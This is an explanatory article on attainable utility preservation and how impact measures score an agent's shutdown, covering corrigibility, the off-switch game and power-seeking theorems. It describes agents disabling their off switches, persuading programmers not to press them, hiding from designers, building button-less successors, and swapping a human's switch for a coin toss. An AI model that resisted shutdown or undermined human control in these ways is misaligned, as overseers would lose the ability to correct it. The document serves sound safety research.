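# Shutdown and the null action in impact measures: what an agent can attain once it has been deactivated

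## Background: agents, goals and the problem of switching them off

An impact measure is a term that designers add to an artificial agent's objective to discourage the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is one such measure. It scores each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. Alexander Turner proposed AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, while he was a graduate student at Oregon State University. To compute the score, a designer has to decide how much an agent can achieve after someone has switched it off. The usual answer is zero. This is partly a bookkeeping convention, but it affects how an AUP agent treats its own off switch.

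### Rewards, values and attainable utility

AUP comes out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. The process is written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also assume that the actions include a null action, written ∅, with which the agent does nothing.

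The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. Suppose a robot brings one cup of coffee per step, earns a reward of 1 for each cup, and has γ = 0.9. Its prospects are then worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10,$$

a finite total even though the coffee never stops. A factor nearer to 1 gives the distant future more weight. In most of their experiments Turner and colleagues set γ at 0.996, and at that setting the same stream of cups is worth 250.

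What an agent can expect also depends on what it does next. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_R(s',a').$$

The first term is the reward for the present step, and the second is the highest value the agent can attain from the next state, discounted by one step. For the coffee robot, bringing a cup has a Q-value of 10. The null action has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot forgoes one cup and can go back to work at the next step.

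Every reward function has its own Q-values. The robot in the kitchen has one set for bringing coffee and another for watering the plants, even if nobody ever asks it to water a plant. These second numbers measure what it could achieve if watering were its goal, and they are what AUP calls attainable utilities. *Towards a New Impact Measure* explains the term with money: utility is like the number of dollars a person has, and attainable utility is like the number of additional dollars the person could get within a year by acting optimally. The two can come apart completely. A millionaire in a coma has plenty of the first and none of the second, while a penniless surgeon with a job offer is the other way round. (The 2018 post works with a somewhat different formalism from the 2019 paper. Its utility functions score whole histories of actions and observations between 0 and 1, and the agent looks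 a fixed number of steps ahead. The idea is the same.)

### Why most goals favour staying on

Nothing in this model refers to survival, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) that a motive to survive arises even if nobody builds it in. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot deliver coffee once it is off.

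*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds in part to the view that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The reply, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro's work of 2008, is that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, one that an agent adopts because it serves some other goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even a robot with no preference between life and death as such must avoid death if death would stop it from finishing its job.

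Suppose a person has one chance, at the end of the present step, to permanently switch off the robot that earns 1 per cup with γ = 0.9. If the person is certain to press the switch and the robot brings its cup, it earns 1 and then nothing. If it spends the step cutting the wire to the switch, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the person presses with probability p, bringing the cup is worth 1 + 9(1 − p), so cutting the wire is worth more whenever p exceeds one in nine.

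The argument is meant to hold for almost any goal, not just the coffee example. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give this claim a formal basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model a dead end as a terminal state, one that no action leads out of. Suppose that each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state is stuck with a single draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to settle gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. More options raise the expected maximum. From symmetries of this kind, they prove that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The theorems concern optimal policies, which are rules of action that get the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues leave the question of whether trained systems behave this way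 to future work.

An obvious exception is an agent whose goal is to be off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building such agents deliberately, and observes that one with access to its own off-button would push it. That is safe in one way, but the agent would be of little use for a task such as fetching coffee.

The argument also requires an agent that can get around being shut down. A simple program shuts down when someone presses the button. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the problem arises when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building new agents that have no button.

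### What corrigibility asks

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. In the broad sense this covers a good deal. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least report them), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and they study it as a small model of the whole problem. For an agent with a shutdown button they set five criteria:

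1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The fifth rules out the trivial solution of an agent that never does anything and so never resists shutdown. The second and third are hard to satisfy together. A designer could give the agent a fixed utility for shutting down after a press. If that utility is too low, the agent will give up some of its normal goal to make a press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will give up some of its normal goal to make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might then do deliberate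 harm so that its programmers press it.

They knew of no utility function that met all five criteria. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed the proposals made since in *Human Control* and found that each failed in some plausible toy example. They also found the target ambiguous, because the five criteria concern an agent's incentives but an observer can test only its behaviour. They therefore offered a behavioural variant, in which the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, ensures that the human does ask when letting it continue would do harm on balance, and never causes its own shutdown to be harmful.

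Work on AUP uses the term "corrigibility" more narrowly. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines it as "an agent's propensity to accept correction and deactivation". This covers the shutdown button but not the requirement about successors.

### What an impact measure is for

Russell's remedy for the coffee robot is to leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it learns something useful when someone presses the switch. Impact measures are instead meant to limit what the agent does in pursuing its goal, in case that goal is wrong.

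Turner and colleagues describe the setting as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers notice mistakes and correct the function, and the agent optimises the new one. A factory robot that walks to the wrong place because of a faulty reward function does no lasting damage to this process, but one that smashes expensive equipment does, because correcting the function won't bring the equipment back. The process also breaks down if the robot hides where the designers can't reach it to make the correction. An impact measure therefore has to preserve both the agent's ability to do the right thing and the designers' ability to tell it what that is.

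Impact measures are attractive because "don't change much" might be far easier to specify than everything people value. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the aim with Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The task requires abilities well beyond present technology, and an impact measure is supposed to ensure that the AI does nothing else. The paper says the designer needs three things: a default world to compare against (the baseline), a way to measure how far an action departs from it, and a model that predicts the action's effects. All three are harder to provide than they sound. For example, if the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop everyone else from changing things. A measure that counts the atoms an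 action moves would treat even lifting a finger as a very large impact.

How much an impact measure could achieve is open to dispute. On the podcast AXRP, Turner separated a practical hope from an ambitious one. The practical hope is a robot that doesn't break things while it works, without anyone having to list those things. The ambitious hope is a very capable AI that still does something fairly good despite an imperfect objective, without changing the world too much. He had become less optimistic about the ambitious hope, partly because firms would compete by gradually raising the permitted impact until someone raised it too far.

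AUP's answer to the measurement question is to look at abilities and leave physical effects alone. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals R₁, …, Rₙ, which can be random and need not include anything people care about. At each step the agent compares its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal after a proposed action with its attainable utility after the null action. It adds up the absolute differences, and a scaled version of that sum comes off its task reward:

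$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. If the agent could attain a value of 10 on some goal after waiting but only 7 after acting, that goal adds 3 to the sum. A rise to 13 would also add 3. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that becomes much more capable generally may also become harder to correct.

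Soares and colleagues had already considered making agents corrigible by adding explicit penalties for behaviour such as deception or blocking the shutdown button, and thought the approach generally unsatisfactory. The agent would still have a motive to look for behaviour that did the forbidden thing without meeting the definition of it. They compared the design to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. AUP names no forbidden acts, so the objection does not apply in that form, but AUP still restrains an agent whose task reward may favour the behaviour the penalty discourages.

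Turner argued informally on AXRP that protecting an agent's ability to pursue random goals could also protect things people want, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. His first example was an agent that dies and so can do neither of two things. The coffee calculation used the same idea when it assigned zero to the steps after shutdown, but a Markov decision process does not require that value. In the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, a terminal state has a reward like any other state, so with γ = 0.9, staying in one forever is worth 5 on average over random goals. AUP requires a value for what an agent can attain while it is off, because it compares two courses of events and the agent may be off in one of them.

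## Attainable utility after deactivation, and how being off differs from doing nothing

The 2018 and 2019 versions of AUP both give an agent zero attainable utility once it is off, but they do so in different ways, and the difference affects when the rule applies.

### The 2018 definition

Turner's 2018 definition describes an agent's existence as a record of what it does and what it observes. At each time step t the agent chooses an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t. One of the available actions is the null action ∅. A history is the record of a run of steps:

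$$h_{t:t+n} = a_t\,o_t\,a_{t+1}\,o_{t+1}\dots a_{t+n}\,o_{t+n}.$$

The history h_{<t} is everything that happened before step t, and H is the set of all possible histories. The agent has a model, p(o_t | h_{<t}a_t), which assigns a probability to each observation o_t based on the history h_{<t} and the current action a_t.

A utility function u gives every history a score between 0 and 1. Turner admits every computable function of this kind, with one restriction:

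$$u : H \to [0,1], \qquad u(\text{empty tape}) = 0.$$

Once an agent has been deactivated, the environment returns a record, called the "tape", that is blank from that moment on, with no further actions or observations. A completely blank tape scores 0 on every goal.

Attainable utility is then the best expected score over a window of steps that runs from t to t + m:

$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}\bigl[u(h_{t:t+m})\bigr].$$

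Each 𝔼 is an average over what the agent might observe at that step, weighted by the probabilities in its model p.

This is an m-step expectimax, a calculation that alternates between averaging over observations, which the agent can't choose, and maximizing over actions, which it can. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost term, u, scores one possible record of the whole window. The calculation averages these scores over the last observation, then takes the maximum over the last action. It repeats these two steps back to the start of the window, but takes no maximum over a_t, because a_t is the action under evaluation.

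Suppose m = 1, so the window covers two steps. A robot in a dark room has a goal that scores 1 if its last observation is of a lit lamp and 0 otherwise. Pressing the lamp's button works 80 per cent of the time, and a lit lamp stays lit. If the robot waits now, its best next action is to press, so its attainable utility after ∅ is 0.8. If it presses now, it can press again if the lamp doesn't light, so its attainable utility is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the robot is off during both steps, its observations can only be blank, so its attainable utility is 0.

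The same holds for any other goal. When the whole window comes after deactivation, every record the agent could produce in it is blank, so u is 0 for each of them, and averaging and maximising over zeros gives 0. Turner mentions one goal that scores 1 for any record, provided the agent is on. An agent can attain this goal perfectly by doing nothing, but the attainable utility for it still drops to 0 at shutdown. He suggested that this goal might even serve as the only auxiliary goal, as a direct measure of the agent's power.

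So a deactivated agent attains zero by stipulation, because only utility functions that score the blank tape zero count. Without this restriction, a function that scored 1 on every history could also score 1 on the blank tape, and an agent could attain it perfectly while unplugged. Adding a constant to a goal's scores ordinarily doesn't change which actions serve it, which is one reason to ask later whether zero is a neutral choice. The goals also score the agent's own record, not the state of the world. If a robot starts an automatic coffee machine and then loses power, the coffee still arrives, but nothing about it appears on the robot's tape, so the robot attains nothing on its coffee goal in a window that opens after the power cut.

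### When only part of the window is blank

The formula scores only the record from t to t + m. The agent's earlier actions affect its predictions, through p, but earn it no credit, so it matters where the window starts.

Suppose the window is four steps long and a coffee goal scores the fraction of those steps on which the robot observes a fresh cup. If the robot brings a cup at each step and a person switches it off after two steps, the tape contains two cups and is then blank, so the goal scores 1/2. The restriction on u applies only to the completely empty tape, so it doesn't reduce this score to 0. In a window that opens after the switch-off, the same goal scores 0.

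The definition even allows a goal of being switched off. Let u be 1 for any record that breaks off partway through the window, and 0 for a full or blank record. This function satisfies the restriction. A working agent could attain 1 by shutting down mid-window, but an agent that was off before the window opened attains 0, although it is in the condition the goal seemed to favour. Turner's remark that attainable utility is always 0 if the agent is shut down is therefore true of windows that begin after the shutdown, but not necessarily of windows that contain it.

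AUP uses windows of two sorts. To judge an action, the agent computes

$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where the weight 2^{−ℓ(u)} makes goals with short descriptions count for more, and the expectations run over what the agent's model predicts it will observe. In the long-term version of this penalty, the agent lets the rest of its plan go by in null actions before the window opens. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the agent judges the opening of the door by comparing two futures. In one it opens the door and then does nothing for two steps. In the other it does nothing for three. Only then does it ask how well it could pursue each goal. In the immediate version, the window opens right after the action. Turner proposes taking the larger of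 the two penalties, so that effects which fade while the agent waits still count.

If a person will press the off switch on the second step, the agent is already off when the long-term window begins, and the zero rule applies in full. The immediate window may still include a step in which the agent is active, and then the score depends on the goal.

The agent divides the penalty by N × ImpactUnit and subtracts this scaled penalty from its task utility. ImpactUnit is the penalty for a deliberately trivial act, such as signalling a small device to make one paperclip, and N is the number of such units the designers allow. Since task utility lies between 0 and 1, a scaled penalty above 1 outweighs anything the action could gain.

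This scheme doesn't fit temporary shutdowns well, such as when a technician switches a robot off for an hour to replace a part. Turner listed as an open problem how an agent should reason about being shut off and later reactivated. A tape that is blank from deactivation onwards can't represent a record that resumes. If records could resume, a window might begin blank and end with observations of coffee, and u(empty tape) = 0 would not determine its score.

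### Shutdown as a state and as the end of an episode

The 2019 version has no tape. It works with a Markov decision process, and Turner and colleagues express the zero rule in two ways.

They write shutdown as a terminal state, s_off, and consider a single auxiliary reward function that pays the agent for being anywhere else:

$$R_{\text{on}}(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \neq s_{\text{off}},\\ 0 & \text{if } s = s_{\text{off}}.\end{cases}$$

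An agent that stays on forever receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. An agent in s_off receives 0 at every step, so its attainable utility is 0 under this reward function. A different reward function could reward the agent for being in s_off, as reward functions in the power-seeking theorems can for terminal states.

Their gridworld experiments remove this freedom by ending the run. A gridworld is a small simulated environment of square cells, and an episode is one run through it. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal cell or after 20 steps. In the environment with an off switch, it also ends if the agent has not disabled the switch within two steps. After the episode ends, the agent can't occupy any state or collect any reward, so its attainable utility is zero for every auxiliary function. The researchers could therefore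 draw 30 auxiliary functions at random without deciding how much reward each would give a deactivated agent.

The drawback of this convenience is that the calculation treats finishing the task the same as being switched off. When the agent steps onto the goal cell, all its auxiliary Q-values go to zero, so the penalty for the step equals everything the agent could have attained by waiting. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by that same total, which makes the scaled penalty exactly 1 and the net reward for reaching the goal 1 − λ. At their default setting of λ = 0.67, the net reward is 0.33. If λ is greater than 1, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward, and the agent never finishes.

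An interruption can also be programmed to leave the agent stuck while the episode continues. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points to a gridworld that works this way. A stuck agent still occupies a cell, and any reward function that gives reward for being in that cell continues to do so, so the agent's attainable utility need not be zero even though it can do nothing. Reachability need not be zero either. The paper's own impact measure, relative reachability, is based on how easily an agent can get to each possible state of the environment, and the paper defines every state as perfectly reachable from itself, so a stuck agent can still "reach" the state it is stuck in. Two programmers could therefore both describe their agent as switched off but build environments that give it different attainable utilities.

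### Doing nothing, shutting down and never having started

Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as one that has the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. This is a reasonable description of a single step seen from outside, since a robot that stands still and a robot without power both leave the vase on its shelf. Turner similarly observed in 2018 that an agent on standby has much the same influence on the outside world as one that is shut down.

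Being off differs from doing nothing in what the agent can do next, which is what AUP measures. The coffee robot that waits for one step still has an attainable utility of 9, but without power its attainable utility is 0. An agent can fail to act in at least four ways, and AUP treats them differently.

| | Is it an action of the agent? | What the agent can attain afterwards | Treatment in AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
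| Taking ∅ while on | Yes | Whatever is attainable from the next situation, which may include a shutdown | Penalty is always zero |
| Shutting itself down | Yes, if the designers provide it | Zero | Penalty is the difference from ∅ |
| A person shutting it down | No | Zero | No penalty for the press itself |
| Never having been on | No | No agent exists to attain anything | Not part of the comparison |

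The null action trivially has zero penalty, however drastic the consequences of waiting, because the difference between ∅ and itself is zero.

Self-shutdown is a separate item on the agent's list of actions. One of Turner's 2018 examples has an agent in the left-hand square of a three-square corridor, with a person nearby who can press its off switch. The agent can do nothing, disable the switch, shut itself down, or move left or right. There are three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for being in each square, and N × ImpactUnit is 0.5. Suppose the agent believes the person will press with probability p. If it takes ∅, it will be off with probability p and otherwise able to attain all three goals. If it shuts itself down, it will be off for certain. The two choices lead to different results only when the person would not have pressed, so the penalty for self-shutdown is 1 − p, and the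 scaled penalty is

$$\frac{1-p}{0.5} = 2(1-p).$$

Turner gives the case of p = 0.95, where the scaled penalty is 0.1. The formula would give 2, enough to rule out self-shutdown, if the person were certain not to press, and 0 if the person were certain to press. In the latter case the agent would end up off either way, and under AUP it would be indifferent between waiting for the switch and shutting itself down. The penalty for ∅ is 0 in all three cases.

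AUP penalises only what the agent does, so it does not penalise the person's press. The press affects the calculation only as part of what the agent's model predicts will follow from each of the agent's actions. If the agent takes ∅ and the person presses, the agent's attainable utility falls from 1 to 0 on every goal, which is the largest fall possible. This fall is not penalised, because the penalty measures the difference between acting and waiting and ignores any fall that comes from waiting. Turner's theorems about off switches depend on this. Turner and colleagues want an agent with a reason to accept shutdown and no reason to shut itself down. A designer could not state that aim if the null action and shutdown were the same action.

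A single null action can also differ from shutdown when a run of null actions would lead to it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent enters s_off unless it chooses an action called disable within its first two steps, and R_on is the only auxiliary reward. Choosing disable at step 1 incurs only a small penalty, even though continuing to do nothing leads to shutdown, because a Q-value assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step onwards. An agent that does nothing at step 1 can still choose disable at step 2 and stay on forever, so it loses almost nothing by waiting once. They put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown itself would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250. (With R_on as they define it, the penalty should be 0, because the agent is on at step 1 in either case. This correction strengthens their point.) To account for the approaching shutdown, the agent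 has to compare whole runs of null actions rather than single ones.

Formally, ∅ need not mean "do nothing", but AUP needs it to be an action after which the agent can carry on. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, refers only to a "distinguished baseline action", a₀, so a designer could in principle choose any action, including shutdown. In the 2019 version, choosing shutdown would make the penalty formula divide by zero, because it divides by the sum of the attainable utilities after a₀, which would all be zero under the zero rule. A different scale would avoid this but leave a worse problem. Any action that left the agent on would incur a penalty equal to everything it could then attain, and switching itself off would be the only action without a penalty.

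### A baseline in which nobody switched the agent on

Some impact measures do compare the agent with its own absence. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is the utility of its task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the weight on the penalty. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To make the comparison precise, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the world given X is not too dissimilar from the world given ¬X. The chance of ¬X can be as small as the designers like, provided it is above zero, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition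 is.

One of their candidates for R describes each world w by a list V_w of the values of an enormous number of variables, perhaps billions, and takes the largest difference that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any such list:

$$R = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

The variables might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Another candidate, which looks more like AUP, takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much learning that X happened would change the expected value of each.

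Neither penalty needs a rule that gives a deactivated agent zero attainable utility. Dhaka has an air pressure whether or not the AI exists, and a utility function over world states can score a world with or without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein do have to leave out variables that follow directly from X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but they never have to specify how much an inactive agent could achieve, because their penalties don't measure what the agent can achieve. AUP does measure this, so it could not simply borrow their baseline. An agent that was never switched on has a blank tape from the beginning and zero attainable utility for every goal, so AUP would again be comparing with zero, as it would if shutdown were the null action.

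The never-activated world also differs from a world in which the AI is running but idle. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and comment on the mere fact that the AI had done something, and that this might affect economic policy or the development of AI. They suggest confining the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is active, to ensure that any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence. Under their penalty, an idle AI could therefore still have some impact if people noticed that it was on, whereas in AUP an idle agent has no impact by definition.

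Later papers don't always distinguish these two baselines. Krakovna and colleagues note that "inaction" can mean either that nobody deployed the agent or that the agent takes the null action at every step, and they use the latter in their experiments. Naiff and Goel call both the "initial inaction baseline", and suggest that for some systems doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string. Deploying a system that outputs empty strings could have different effects from never deploying it. For example, customers who get blank replies from a help service will complain, but if the company had never launched the service, they would have telephoned instead.

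The never-activated world may not stay free of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try to turn the AI on again. The baseline would then contain the AI after a short delay. They point to methods that might stop the AI from taking such later attempts into account, but do not give the details.

Both ways of fixing the baseline at the start have another defect, which explains why AUP uses neither. Krakovna and colleagues built an environment in which a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent never acts, the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized for deviating from the baseline for as long as the rescued vase survives. When the penalty counted changes in either direction, the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the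 reward, and put it back to break. The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive because each step's comparison starts from the present situation, with the vase already safe and the agent already on. Deactivation then affects the comparison only if it could result from what the agent does now, or from its doing nothing now.

### A moving car

The distinctions are clearest when the agent can't stand still. Suppose it is driving a car at 30 metres per second towards a bend. It chooses an action ten times a second, and its passenger is holding a cup of coffee.

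If the agent takes ∅ once, the car travels three metres without a new steering command. The agent can correct the steering at the next step, so its attainable utility, which assumes the best possible driving from then on, hardly changes. If the agent instead powers down its computer, the car may cover the same three metres in the same way, but the agent can no longer steer, so its attainable utility is already zero before the car reaches the bend.

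A long run of null actions can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. An agent that judges its effects against that outcome has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the worry to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

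The zero rule makes this worse. Suppose the crash would destroy the agent's computer, and the agent compares attainable utilities after enough null actions for the crash to have happened. The baseline is then zero for every goal. Spilling the coffee and then doing nothing also ends in a crash, so its penalty is zero. Powering down also leaves the agent with zero attainable utility for every goal, so it has no long-term penalty, and only AUP's immediate penalty would apply to it. Now suppose a single action would bring the car to a safe stop at the roadside, after which the agent could do nothing without causing harm and its computer would survive. The safe stop incurs the largest penalty of the three, because everything the agent could still attain counts as a difference from the baseline.

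That assumes the agent is already on the road. An AUP agent in a garage with the engine off instead compares staying put with pulling out into traffic and then doing nothing, which would be a disaster. Turner wanted this effect, arguing that a penalty calculated as if the agent acts and then stands idle for a long time also covers plans that would do great damage if someone disabled the agent halfway. He also reported the corollary that AUP agents shouldn't be expected to commit to a plan during which a lapse would have a large impact, even if the completed plan would have a small one. Driving carries this risk from beginning to end, so a sufficiently far-sighted AUP agent might never leave the garage.

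If nobody had ever activated the agent, the car would still be in the garage, the coffee would be in its cup in the kitchen, and the passenger might have taken the train. Measured against that world, spilling the coffee does count as an effect, but so do the journey and whatever the passenger does on arrival. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better default for the car is to keep following the road, but they add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

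The effect of the car's off switch depends on how it is wired. If the switch cuts power to the computer, the car goes straight on at the bend. Processes the agent started, such as a cruise control, may also keep running after it is off, and Turner left open whether that would be a problem in practice. *Shutdown utility function*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, distinguishes two things a designer might want an agent to do when someone presses its shutdown button. The first is to "just switch yourself off and do nothing else". The second is to safely abandon all its plans with little impact, then suspend itself to disk with its log files intact. Arbital calls the second an abort utility function and considers it better but harder to build. In the car, aborting would mean braking at the roadside before powering down. The agent is still choosing actions while the car brakes,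 so the zero rule applies only after the agent has suspended itself.

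## What the zero rule makes costly: avoiding shutdown and causing it

Under the zero rule, the agent can attain none of its goals once it is off. An action that changes the chance of shutdown therefore changes the agent's attainable utility for nearly all its auxiliary goals. AUP penalises changes in either direction, so it can heavily penalise both avoiding a shutdown and causing one. Whether the penalty stops the agent depends on how much it would gain by acting and on the number by which the designers divide the penalty.

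### How a penalty rules an action out

In the 2018 version the agent ranks whole plans. It starts with the plan's task utility and subtracts the scaled penalty of every action in it:

$$\text{Value} = u_A - \frac{\text{Penalty}(a_0)+\text{Penalty}(a_1)+\dots+\text{Penalty}(a_n)}{N\times\text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

Here u_A is the plan's task utility, and a_0 to a_n are its actions. Each penalty is a weighted sum of absolute differences, so it can't be negative, and no later action can lower the total penalty. An agent that saves a vase and then breaks it to restore the original course of events is penalized for both actions.

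Doing nothing is always worth at least 0, so the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1, however well it would serve the task.

Turner added two safeguards. The first is for an agent that makes a new plan at every step and so could ignore penalties it has already incurred. Suppose each press of a button carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a fair chance of completing the task. An unlucky agent would keep pressing indefinitely, because each new plan would look worth its penalty. Turner therefore subtracts past penalties from the score of any plan that involves acting, and resets the total only at the end of each epoch, a planning period that might last a century.

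The second safeguard protects ImpactUnit, which the agent recalculates at every step. A larger unit would shrink every scaled penalty, so any action the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is just enough to rule it out. Turner also suggests setting the unit to the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar trivial acts, and then keeping the lowest value ever recorded, so that the unit is at most the impact of making one paperclip.

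### The three-square corridor

Turner's main example is the three-square corridor, with one auxiliary goal for each square. The agent's task is to be in the left-hand square, where it already stands. N is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5. The agent believes there is a 95 per cent chance that the person will try to switch it off.

A working agent can walk to any of the squares, so it can attain 1 on each goal. An agent that is off attains 0 on all three. The calculation therefore depends only on whether the agent ends up on or off:

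| Agent's action | Person tries to press (95%) | Person does not (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Off: attains 0 | On: attains 1 |
| Disable the switch | On: attains 1 | On: attains 1 |
| Shut itself down | Off: attains 0 | Off: attains 0 |

Disabling the switch makes a difference only in the first column, where it raises attainable utility from 0 to 1 on each goal:

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{disable}) = \frac{95}{100}\times\frac{|0-1|+|0-1|+|0-1|}{3} = \frac{19}{20}.$$

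Dividing by 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, which rules the action out. Shutting itself down makes a difference only in the second column, so its scaled penalty is only 0.1. That is too low to rule out shutdown, but the agent does nothing instead, because by shutting down it would lose its place in the left-hand square in the 5 per cent of cases where the person would have left it alone.

The result depends on measuring attainable utility rather than the utility the agent actually receives. Turner made this comparison in reply to a critic. An agent that stays in the left-hand square scores on only one of the three goals, so a penalty based on actual utility would be about 0.32 for disabling the switch instead of 0.95. After scaling, the penalty would be 0.63, and an agent with enough to gain would accept that penalty and disable the switch.

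An ImpactUnit of 0.5 is far too large to be realistic, because it means that making one paperclip halves what the agent could attain. Turner expected real values to be small enough that the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown would almost always be far above 1.

### Other probabilities

Turner works out only particular cases, but a general formula follows from his definitions. Let p be the probability that the agent will be off if it takes ∅, and let V be the weighted average of what it could attain on its auxiliary goals if it stayed on. Taking ∅ leaves it with an expected attainable utility of (1 − p)V. Suppose that one action guarantees it stays on, another guarantees it goes off, and neither affects V in any other way. Then

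$$\text{Penalty}(\text{avoid}) = |V-(1-p)V| = pV,$$

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{shut down}) = |0-(1-p)V| = (1-p)V.$$

The penalties for avoiding shutdown and for causing it always add up to V. When shutdown is nearly certain, the penalty for avoiding it is close to V and the penalty for causing it is close to zero. The reverse is true when shutdown is very unlikely.

The first formula depends on counting gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that expects to be deactivated if it does nothing and considers hiding in the factory. Hiding raises its attainable utility compared with deactivation, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero for hiding, though it would still penalize the agent for shutting itself down.

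An action whose only effect is to change the probability of shutdown from p to q has a penalty of |q − p|V. This includes indirect methods, such as talking the person out of pressing the switch or provoking them into it. Soares and colleagues were troubled by incentives to prevent or cause a press. AUP doesn't remove these incentives, but it penalizes acting on them.

Turner hoped that this would make agents sensitive to approval. If the designers commit to switching the agent off only when they see it misbehave, anything they would object to also raises the chance of shutdown, and the agent is penalized for the increase. With V = 1 and N × ImpactUnit = 0.01, for example, any action that shifts the probability of shutdown by more than one percentage point is ruled out. But Turner acknowledged that almost any action will shift the probability a little, if only through noise in the agent's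 model, and that ImpactUnit does not account for this noise. He also noted that an agent would do small harms only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

The formula protects the overall probability of shutdown, which is not quite the same as the person's control over it. Suppose the person will inspect the agent and switch it off if they find a fault, and the chance that they find one is one half. The agent could replace their switch with a coin toss. It would still have a one-half chance of being off, so under the three position goals its expected attainable utility would be unchanged and the penalty would be zero, although the person would no longer decide whether it is shut down. Turner described the agent as preserving people's ability to shut it down in the worlds where they want to. For that to hold here, the auxiliary goals would have to distinguish an agent that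 stays on after passing inspection from one that stays on after failing it.

### When the cost is enough

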